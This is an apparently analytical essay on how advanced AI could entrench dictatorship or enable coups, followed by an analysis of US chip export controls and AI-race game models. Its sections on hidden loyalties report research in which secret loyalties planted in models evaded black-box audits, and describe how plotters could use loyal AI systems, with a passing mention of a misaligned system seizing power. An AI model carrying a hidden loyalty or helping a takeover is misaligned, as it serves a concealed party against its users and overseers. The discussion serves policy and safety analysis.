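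Even a dictator needs supporters, who can refuse his orders or abandon him. AI could remove that need by replacing soldiers, police and officials with automated ones that always obey, as MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI also made manufacturing much faster, a company might be able to build its own automated army.

This change could matter most in countries where refusing orders works now. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other commanders carried out the order. Replacing soldiers with machines would have changed little in Beijing but might have changed the outcome in Seoul. Automation could therefore narrow the gap between democracies and dictatorships by removing a protection that mainly democracies have.

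A government could probably replace officials who refuse orders sooner than it could replace soldiers who do, because paperwork is easier to automate than policing a city, which no army can yet do without people.

### Finding dissent early

Secret police forces have usually collected more information than they could read. In 1989 the East German Stasi had about 91,000 employees and well over 100,000 informants to watch 16 million people. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei fears that a powerful AI could search billions of conversations and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so openly. The police could then break up an opposition movement before its members found one another.

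Some of the best evidence that AI surveillance helps a regime comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts (ScienceBlog, *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*).

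Protests might have died down anyway, so the researchers used the weather to test whether the technology made a difference. Weather that makes protests more likely produced less unrest in places that had already bought a lot of facial-recognition AI than it did elsewhere. This is fairly strong evidence, although a police force that buys cameras may also hire more officers or censor more, and those measures would then explain part of the difference.

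The companies that won the contracts then developed more products for both commercial customers and the government. Repression therefore helped the AI industry, which supplied better tools for repression.

A government can use AI against its critics without having a frontier developer, because facial recognition is much simpler than a frontier model. This risk therefore depends more on which government uses the AI than on which company is at the frontier. Better models would mainly help with what cameras cannot do, such as inferring people's opinions from their messages.

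### Models with hidden loyalties

A model can also serve someone its users don't know about. Whoever controls the training could teach it to behave normally until it had a chance to help a particular politician, executive or foreign government. If an army and several ministries then adopted the model, it would be working for that person or government inside each of them.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty to a politician in test models and found that outside audits mostly missed it, while checks of the training data caught it. Customers rarely see that data, so the developer's own staff are in the best position both to plant a hidden loyalty and to find one.

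Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) observe in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced AI systems will first exist inside the companies that develop them. If those systems speed up a company's own research, it could gain a great deal of power before outsiders noticed, without hiding anything in the models it sells. This risk depends mostly on the company and on who inside it has access to the systems, so it could arise in San Francisco as easily as in Hangzhou.

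### From a lead in AI to military dominance

A government with far better AI than its rivals might be able to dominate them by force. Amodei compares the weaker side to mice at war with humans, and he doubts that nuclear weapons would be enough to protect it. A powerful AI might locate nuclear submarines, disable the satellites that detect launches or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. It might also help a government take over another country through surveillance and propaganda, without any single act that clearly called for a nuclear response.

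Nobody has built an AI that provides a decisive military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that such an AI would have to improve military capability in a sudden leap and undermine nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals could roughly keep up or threaten the leader's project before it succeeded.

A small lead could grow, however, if AI made economic growth keep accelerating. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with two economies on the same path, each with size e^(t²) at time t, where one is a single unit of time ahead. The ratio of their sizes is then

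e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

which is about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would stay the same. The example assumes that the follower can't catch up by copying or stealing the leader's technology, which has been hard to prevent so far.

How a dominant country would act depends on who governs it. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not use them to force the Soviet Union to submit. This is modest evidence of restraint, because it had only a small number of bombs, but few people would have wanted Stalin to have the monopoly instead.

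Even if no country became dominant, governments could still use AI against their own citizens. Amodei worries about a world divided into blocs, each too strong for the others to defeat or for its own people to overthrow.

### Amodei's ranking

Amodei ranks four kinds of actor by how much they worry him, based on how much access they have to AI, how much political power they start with, and whether they have a history of repression. The table lists them from most to least worrying.

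| Actor | Access to AI | Existing power | Record of repression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Communist Party | Second to the United States, and likeliest to overtake it | Full control of a state | Mass surveillance, including of the Uyghur minority |
| Democracies competitive in AI | Includes the leading country | Armies and intelligence agencies, with legal limits | Safeguards at home, some of them eroding |
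| Non-democracies with large data centres | Could seize the centres to run frontier models, but could not develop them | Control of a state | Mostly less severe than China's |
| AI companies | Train the models and know them best | No state authority, but up to hundreds of millions of users | None comparable to a state's |

Amodei does not say how much weight he gives each criterion, and his ranking depends on those weights. Ranked by access alone, the leading American companies and their government would come before the Chinese Communist Party, which he puts first because of the other two criteria. Someone who thinks a new dictatorship is most likely to come from people with early access to the best models could reasonably move AI companies from last place to near the top.

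Amodei also has an interest in the result, because he runs an American company that competes with Chinese ones and sells to the US government. He admits that he finds it awkward to assess AI companies, but he still ranks his own side among the dangers. He wants democracies to arm themselves with AI and deny chips to China, but he would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He notes that the US government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the constitution, and that AI could infer each citizen's loyalties from the recordings.

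### How a small group could take over a democracy

Amodei's second category could become much worse without a foreign victory. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a few people could use AI to seize power even in an established democracy. The plotters might be a head of state, military officers or the leaders of an AI company.

In an ordinary coup, plotters have to recruit officers and officials, and anyone they approach may report them. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could help plotters avoid this risk. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that openly obey only him. Someone could give the systems a hidden loyalty. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use thousands of copies to plan the coup, break into computers and design weapons. A president and a company chief might also work together, with the president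 supplying legal authority and the chief supplying the AI.

These arguments are about what could happen, and they have no track record. Successful coups in rich, long-established democracies have been extremely rare, partly because plotters needed many people to cooperate. The historical record would become less reassuring as AI replaced those people. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-Enabled Coups* pointed out that plotters who relied on AI this way would also give a misaligned system an easy chance to take power for itself.

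Several of the remedies proposed by Davidson and colleagues would work under any government willing to adopt them. Developers could train models to refuse to help with coups and check them for hidden loyalties. An army could buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single company or official could turn all of the army's systems against the state. A democracy is more likely to adopt these remedies because its legislature and opposition parties have an obvious interest in them.

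Katzke and Futerman use this danger to argue against racing China to superintelligence. Supporters of a race often argue that a Chinese victory would end liberal democracy, and they assume that superintelligence would overwhelm any foreign army. Katzke and Futerman reply that it would then overwhelm domestic opponents too. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, and democracy would survive only if the few people in control chose to preserve it. A race increases this danger because the project has to be fast and secret, which leaves little room for public oversight.

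An AI that could plan, administer and police would help whoever controlled it to govern a city or arrest an opponent. The US nuclear monopoly did not make American generals rulers of their own country, but that is only limited reassurance about AI, because an atomic bomb is useless for those tasks.

Katzke and Futerman still prefer a world led by the United States to one led by China or Russia, as long as the United States remains a liberal democracy. Their argument reduces the identity effect but doesn't reverse it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a Chinese victory would have a 90% chance of leaving power with an unaccountable few. If an American victory carried no such risk, the difference would be 90 percentage points. If it carried a 30% risk, the difference would be 60 points, and if a hurried, secret project raised that risk to 60%, the difference would fall to 30 points.

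### Repression at home and aggression abroad

A political system that restrains a government at home may not restrain it abroad. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticises Amodei for dividing the world into democracies and autocracies. It argues that autocracy describes how a country treats its own people, while foreigners should ask whether the country is aggressive, and that the United States is more aggressive than China. The essay cites the Vietnam War, the wars that followed the 11 September attacks, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threats to take Greenland by force. It finds nothing comparable in China's record and recommends working with China on rules for AI.

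This is a serious objection to any argument that China would use AI to dominate other countries simply because it is a dictatorship.

But a permanent AI-backed dictatorship in China would be a catastrophe for its about 1.4 billion people, even if it never attacked another country. China has also used force abroad, as when it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and it refuses to rule out force against Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people. Its relative restraint may partly reflect weakness. For most of the time since 1945, it could not have fought the distant wars that the United States fought, but a large lead in AI would remove that limit.

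The evidence therefore shows clearly that a Chinese lead carries a greater risk of repression at home than an American one. The two countries' records on domination abroad are harder to compare, and people who weigh past wars heavily may conclude that an American lead is more dangerous there.

### Six AI systems in six countries

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) tested whether AI systems in democracies differ from those in autocracies, as they should if regime type is a good guide. They studied six systems that governments or police use or have tried, collecting public evidence such as journalists' investigations, audits, purchasing notices and leaked screenshots, mostly over a month in mid-2025. They compared the systems at ten stages, from the original idea and the purchase to testing, oversight and current use, and looked for features that helped with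 authoritarian practices such as weakening accountability or punishing people before they had done anything.

| System | Country and regime type | Purpose | Example of what the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, liberal democracy | Reading number plates | Police gave vague reasons for searches, so audits were ineffective |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, electoral democracy | Finding suspects | Operators had wide discretion and little regulation |
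| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands, liberal democracy | Detecting welfare fraud | It wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Israel, electoral democracy | Identifying military targets in Gaza | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China, closed autocracy | Policing Xinjiang | It helped police select Uyghurs for detention on arbitrary grounds |
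| Sfera | Russia, electoral autocracy | Paying for the Moscow metro by face | Police used it to detain protesters |

Sania and colleagues found many of the same features in both types of regime, including widespread data-sharing, weak rules and human checks that staff could ignore. They had expected large differences, and they conclude that regime type alone does not explain which systems enable authoritarian practices. The Israeli military disputes part of the account of Lavender and says its analysts verify that targets meet legal criteria.

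One system per country is too small a sample to show how common such features are in each. The researchers also chose systems with enough public documentation in English, and they postponed studying the features that restrain abuse, where a democracy should have its advantage.

The later history of the six systems gives some support to that idea. Amsterdam dropped SlimmeCheck after audits found bias, while the Chinese platform contributed to mass detention and continued to expand. But a democracy used Lavender on people who could not vote in its elections, which suggests that democratic checks protect a government's own citizens better than they protect other people.

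### How democratic the United States and China are

V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg, rates countries from 0 to 1 on how liberal and democratic they are, using an index that covers elections, civil liberties and limits on the executive. *Democracy Report 2026*, by Nord, Altman and colleagues, ranks China in the lowest tenth of countries and the United States 51st of 179. The gap between them is still very large.

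American democracy is also weakening quickly. V-Dem lowered the country's score from 0.75 for 2024 to 0.57 for 2025, about three times the next-largest fall in any country that year. Nord and colleagues no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. Limits on the president weakened most. Pew Research Center notes that legislative and judicial constraints fell to their lowest levels in more than a century. These are the limits that would matter if a president tried to use AI to stay in power.

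V-Dem bases its scores on the judgement of experts, typically five or more for each question, and gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the latest American figure. Some political scientists suspect that pessimistic experts exaggerate democratic decline. Andrew Little and Anne Meng found few signs of a worldwide decline in more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections. The American score for elections also held up better than the rest, although V-Dem reassesses many election questions only in election years. The ratings describe the end of 2025, so they do not reflect the November 2026 midterms.

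The democracy ratings support Amodei's decision to rank the Chinese Communist Party above democratic governments as a danger. They also show that a country's rating can change a lot within one or two generations of models. But they don't measure some things that matter for an AI-enabled coup, such as how many companies have frontier models and who can give orders to military AI.

### Country, government, company and individual

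"An American developer" or "a Chinese developer" can refer to four things that change at different speeds. The country's constitution and legal traditions usually change slowly. The government of the day can change its aims and its respect for the law within months. A company can get new owners or drop a policy overnight. The fourth is a single person inside the company, who sometimes matters more than the other three.

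A country's government can behave very differently under different leaders. Under Mao Zedong, the Chinese Communist Party caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961. Under Deng Xiaoping, who led China from 1978, the same party allowed markets and private business, and hundreds of millions of people escaped poverty. It also sent the army against protesters in 1989. What a dictatorship does depends heavily on its leader because few people can overrule him, so not knowing who will lead China adds a lot of uncertainty to any forecast.

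Companies also differ, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in their dealings with the Pentagon. Controls inside a company can fail too. OpenAI's board had the formal power to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, and dismissed him in November 2023. Whether or not the dismissal was justified, the board had to take him back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

The influence of individuals is easiest to see at Elon Musk's xAI. In May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI said someone had changed the chatbot's instructions without permission. Two months later, users found that a new version sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before it answered political questions. Users noticed both problems quickly because they were crude, but a loyalty carefully trained into a model would be much harder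 to spot.

A developer's nationality is good evidence about the legal system it works under, and weaker evidence about the other things that affect this risk. The United States and China differ enough as countries that nationality should still count for a lot. But if the danger is a secret plot inside a company, whether several people have to approve changes to its models may matter more than where it has its headquarters.

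### When the outcome lasts

Past dictatorships have ended through defeat, revolt, reform or a leader's death. AI might prevent several of these endings. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a regime could store its values in AI systems, copy them exactly and have the AI enforce them. Unlike human guards, the AI would not age or change its loyalties.

A longer-lasting regime makes a small difference in probability more important. Suppose that developer *a* is more likely than developer *b* to produce a dictatorship, that the dictatorship would do harm v each year under either, and that it has a constant chance d of ending in any year. It will then last 1/d years on average, and the identity effect is

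[P(a) − P(b)] × v / d

Suppose the two developers differ by 1 percentage point and v is 1. If the dictatorship has a 2% chance of ending each year, it lasts 50 years on average and the identity effect is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. If the chance is 0.1%, it lasts 1,000 years on average and the effect is 10. Choosing the wrong developer then does 20 times as much harm, although the difference between the two is still 1 percentage point.

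Uncertainty about which developer is worse reduces the effect again. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that *a* is more dangerous by 1 point and a 40% chance that *b* is more dangerous by the same amount. The expected difference is then 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points, and the effect over 1,000 years falls from 10 to 2. Anyone whose argument relies on very long-lasting outcomes therefore needs good reasons to think that one developer is worse.

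Today's institutions may be a poor source of such reasons, because they developed when governments needed their citizens. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, a podcast episode with Tom Davidson, links the spread of democracy to the Industrial Revolution, when countries needed educated and empowered people to compete. If AI does most of the work and fighting, a government will lose much less by ignoring the public.

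Fast technological progress could also make institutions that work well now too slow. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's technological progress packed into ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which lasted 13 days, would have been over in 31 hours. Courts and legislatures often take months to decide a case or pass a law, so a president or company could take control before they act. An autocracy can decide faster, but fewer people in it can object to a bad decision.

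The Chinese Communist Party's present behaviour may also be a poor guide to its future behaviour. If it no longer feared an uprising, it might see less reason to punish critics, and life in China could become freer in some respects. But there is little precedent for this. Xi Jinping tightened controls on speech and civil society after 2012, even though the party faced no serious rival. Any new freedoms would also depend on the rulers' goodwill, and citizens would have no way to regain them if the rulers changed their minds.

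The safeguards most likely to last don't depend on human soldiers refusing orders or on courts acting quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. That would make it harder for any one government or company, even one that looked trustworthy when it took the lead, to gain power the others could not check.

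## How denying chips by nationality changes who leads and by how much

Spreading data centres across democratic countries leaves open who else should get advanced chips. The US government decides this largely by nationality, withholding them from companies based in China and some other countries. Withholding chips lowers the risk of catastrophe only if Chinese developers end up with less compute, the shortage makes them less likely to lead or puts them further behind, and the American leader makes good use of its longer lead. China's reaction could cancel part of the benefit.

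### What the United States withholds, and from whom

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the limits a year later, after Nvidia, the leading designer of such chips, had made slightly weaker ones for Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have extended licensing to the whole world, but the Trump administration never enforced it. In April 2025 the administration banned sales of the H20, the chip that Nvidia then made for China, and it relented that summer. In December it allowed sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap shipments to China and Macau at half of what American customers receive, and an independent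 laboratory must examine every shipment. China had already restricted exports of critical minerals in retaliation for earlier controls, and it answered the H200 offer by steering its companies towards Chinese chips. Only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November 2026, according to an estimate by Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*

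Until that month, Chinese companies could usually rent chips they could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, explains that the bureau decided in 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export. Chinese companies could therefore use restricted chips in Malaysia or Singapore without breaking American law.

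The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since 19 November, closes most of this gap. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that an overseas data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Group D:5 lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

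The rule covers a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary because of its parent, wherever the subsidiary's staff and servers are. If the whole group moved its headquarters to Singapore, it could fall outside the headquarters test with the same engineers and plans, although suppliers must also check for Chinese ownership or control. The list of countries is based on arms embargoes, not political systems, so Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy, is not on it, though shipping chips there requires a licence under a different provision. The test also doesn't depend on how careful a company is. Z.ai and DeepSeek need the same licence, although Z.ai's recent safeguards were clearly better than DeepSeek's earlier ones. Officials review applications case by case and could consider safety, but the rule's stated purposes are to keep compute from helping foreign militaries and intelligence services with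 weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives

989.4 × 16 ≈ 15,830

12,000,000 / 15,830 ≈ 758

The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 standard servers with eight chips each. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 in under two months, using 2,048 chips with the same processing performance as the H100. With 760 chips, that run would have taken about five months, and frontier models now need far more compute than V3 did. A start-up could still rent enough chips to build a product on someone else's model, but a developer could not get near the frontier with so few.

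Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres which share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a large cluster between buildings. A data centre that bought its chips for local customers also needs a licence before it switches to serving large Chinese customers. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt.

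The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting conditions, so nationality can also help a company get chips. A gap remains inside the United States, where Chinese companies may legally build data centres and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) note in *No Red Flags*.

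### How much compute the controls can take away

Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. The rest consists of Chinese chips and American ones that companies bought legally.

Rental was growing quickly before the new rule. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a *South China Morning Post* estimate that Chinese companies had remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast dates from October, so comparing it with actual access will give a rough measure of the rule's effect. Within two weeks of the rule, according to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and banks put loans for related data centres on hold.

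Smuggling is harder to measure. The Singapore company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Other routes depend less on one company. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces restricted chips to Chinese universities and through neighbouring countries, using Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data.

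The largest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip production. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) report in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about a million of them. The number would be lower if many of the chips were newer models that use more power.

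Public trade statistics support part of that figure. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the price Megaspeed paid, about $34,000 per chip, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 95,000 chips. Nanos and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, estimate that public statistics show at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026, enough to buy over 300,000 chips. Some of this trade may be in ordinary servers, although the average price in the Malaysian and Indonesian figures, $350,000 to $450,000 per server, is typical of AI servers. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest source is re-export from the United States. Smuggling of several hundred thousand chips therefore looks likely, but the full million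 depends on SemiAnalysis's private data.

Chinese factories cannot yet replace this supply. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Each has about 80% of an H100's processing performance, so a full year's output would provide roughly half as much compute as Chinese companies were renting abroad. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

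Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) projects how many times more compute the United States will have than Chinese companies can use. In its permissive scenario, Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the government enforces the limits on rental, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

| US policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow growth in Chinese chip output | Gap in 2030, fast growth |
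|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement doubles the 2027 compute gap from 6 times to 12 times. That fits Grunewald's estimate, because removing half of China's compute would double the ratio. But 12 times looks like an upper limit, since smuggled chips already in China will keep working.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, argues that tighter controls speed up China's own chip industry. If that effect were as strong as possible, Chinese output would grow slowly under a permissive policy and quickly under a strict one. The gap in 2030 would then be fivefold under either policy, and strictness would only widen it for a few years before that. The effect is probably weaker, because Beijing was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022 and discouraged companies from buying American chips even when Washington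 allowed the sales. Still, denial works best in the next few years, so anyone who wants to use the extra time will have to do so soon.

### From less compute to a longer lead

Suppose that both countries' compute grows by a factor g each year and that the United States has R times as much as China. China then reaches the present American level after

T = ln R / ln g

years. If compute triples every year, a gap of 6 times corresponds to 1.6 years and a gap of 12 times to 2.3 years. Doubling the gap adds about seven and a half months, whatever its size to begin with.

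The gap between the best American and Chinese models, roughly eight months by CAISI's estimate, is much shorter than this formula implies. National chip totals are a poor guide to a single company's training runs, because most of a country's chips may be serving customers. Chinese developers can also read published research and train on the answers of American models, both of which take less compute than discovering the same things. The figure of seven and a half months is therefore probably too high for the near future.

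It could become too low if AI systems take over AI research. The number of chips a developer had would then determine how many artificial researchers it could run, so a shortage would slow its discoveries as well as its training. Rhodium Group describes this as the central disagreement in the American debate. Anthropic and many supporters of controls expect the leader to gain a decisive advantage at that point, while Huang and his allies expect the effects to come gradually.

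No one has measured how likely a Chinese developer is to take the lead, but founders of both a Chinese and an American AI company think chips matter. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In May 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor with unlimited compute. Liang's statement is stronger evidence, because Clark's company competes with DeepSeek and supports the chip controls.

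If the best Chinese developer is eight months behind on average, and luck and breakthroughs shift this gap according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six months, the developer is ahead 9% of the time. If denying chips adds four months to the average gap, the chance falls to 2%. The eight and four months are plausible, and the standard deviation is a guess. Whatever the exact numbers, denial can remove at most the chance that Chinese developers had of leading, so when they are already well behind, it mainly changes the length of the American lead.

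### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

A longer lead might let the leader take more care. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea mathematically.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team values a rival's success as much as its own, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

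In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the cut brings an expected gain of εse/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs ε/n. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost:

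s = μ / (e × n)

If this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. With μ at 1, two teams and maximum enmity, s is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five such teams face an 80% chance. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, the chance falls to zero. The risk rises with enmity and the number of teams, and falls when μ is high, meaning that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Companies today know a good deal about each other's abilities, so the version with public information is closer to reality. The leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. If it chooses safety s, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety below s − Δ, which makes winning worth at most s − Δ. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore has no reason to take the risk as long as

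s ≤ Δ / e

and this is how safe the leader can afford to be. Knowing each other's position makes things worse on average. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because teams that know they are close together take more risks.

Chip denial can change both the lead (Δ) and enmity (e). If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4. Doubling the lead raises safety to 0.8. If the policy also doubles enmity, safety stays at 0.4. If it doubles enmity but lengthens the lead only to 0.3, safety falls to 0.3. In this model, denial makes the leader more cautious when it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

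However, the lead that matters is the one over the nearest rival, which for an American company is probably another American company. Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity between all teams. If lead and enmity instead vary by rival, the leader's safety cannot exceed the lowest ratio of lead to enmity, Δ/e. For example, if an American rival is 0.05 behind with an enmity of 0.2, and a Chinese rival is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.6, the American rival limits the leader's safety to 0.25 and the Chinese one limits it to 0.5. Denying chips to the Chinese company could double its distance from the leader and still leave the leader's safety at 0.25.

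In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a handful of American companies racing for customers and investors' money. The US government could slow all of them down together, but it cannot do that to companies in China. If it did slow the American companies, their lead over China would limit how cautious they could be, and chip denial would start to matter for safety. Rhodium Group summarises a related argument from supporters of strict controls, that the United States can risk pacing its own development only if China slows down too. Without limits at home, chip denial would leave most of the pressure to cut corners in place.

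Denial may also affect how careful the Chinese companies are. A developer with few chips has to choose between testing its model and improving it, so a shortage could make its models less safe at any given level of ability. There is no clear sign of this yet. Chinese safety research has grown recently with the controls in force, although nobody knows how much it would have grown without them.

### Two countries that would both rather slow down

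Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, object that the older model does not account for the incentives behind decisions to invest. In their model, published by the research organisation RAND, two identical countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks. The first to reach AGI receives a benefit A and the other a smaller benefit B. If either country accelerates, both suffer a loss c, which covers disasters such as misuse, loss of control and war. If only one accelerates, the other reaches AGI first with probability x, which is less than one half.

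When the other country goes slowly, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. It is worth doing if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Both countries then race, although both would be better off if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so a promise to slow down won't hold unless it can be enforced. If c is larger than the left-hand side, mutual restraint becomes stable, because neither country gains by breaking it. But a mutual race is also stable, because once one country has accelerated, the other incurs c whether or not it races, and going slowly only lowers its chance of winning.

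With A at 100, B at 40 and x at 0.2, the gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 60 = 18. The countries race if they believe the cost c is 10, and can agree to hold back if they believe it is 30. Because their choice depends on this belief, convincing evidence that a system had nearly escaped control could do more to encourage restraint than a change in the balance of chips.

The RAND model does not include a lead, but a small change shows how chip denial might fit into it. Let c be 10, and suppose that a large American lead makes the outcome less uncertain, so that accelerating raises either country's chance of coming first by only 0.15. The gain is then 0.15 × 60 = 9, which is less than c, so neither country has reason to start a race. Now suppose that China takes the controls as a sign that the United States would deny it the benefits of AGI after winning, and lowers its estimate of B from 40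 to 20. Its gain becomes 0.15 × 80 = 12, which is more than c, so China accelerates, and the United States does best to accelerate as well.

In both models, denying chips helps by making the lead more secure and does harm by increasing the fear of what losing would mean. Armstrong and colleagues represent that fear by enmity, and Abraham and colleagues by the difference between A and B. Neither quantity has been measured, so we cannot tell from the models whether the present controls help. The models do imply that Washington could reduce the harm without giving up the lead, for instance by credibly promising to share medical or economic benefits.

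Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, any of which could bring AGI. Restraint can last if each country threatens to race permanently once the other does, AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, and slow development is better for both countries in the meantime. The threat weakens as AGI seems closer. By this logic, an agreement would be easier to reach before AI systems can build their own successors.

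### Whether leaders use a lead to slow down

Leaders have rarely given up much of a lead for caution. The United States began the Manhattan Project for fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was not close to building one. The project continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because of that finding. After the war, the United States offered to put nuclear weapons under international control, but it kept building them during the talks, which failed. Its stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to about 170 in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

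AI companies have sometimes delayed releasing a model for a few months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months on testing and safety work before releasing it in March 2023. No rival had released anything as good by then. Anthropic had an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race, but the race began anyway after OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November.

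The most recent test concerns Anthropic, which Karpf describes as currently winning. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law and some voluntary steps by Anthropic. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it delayed a major training run by at least six weeks. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

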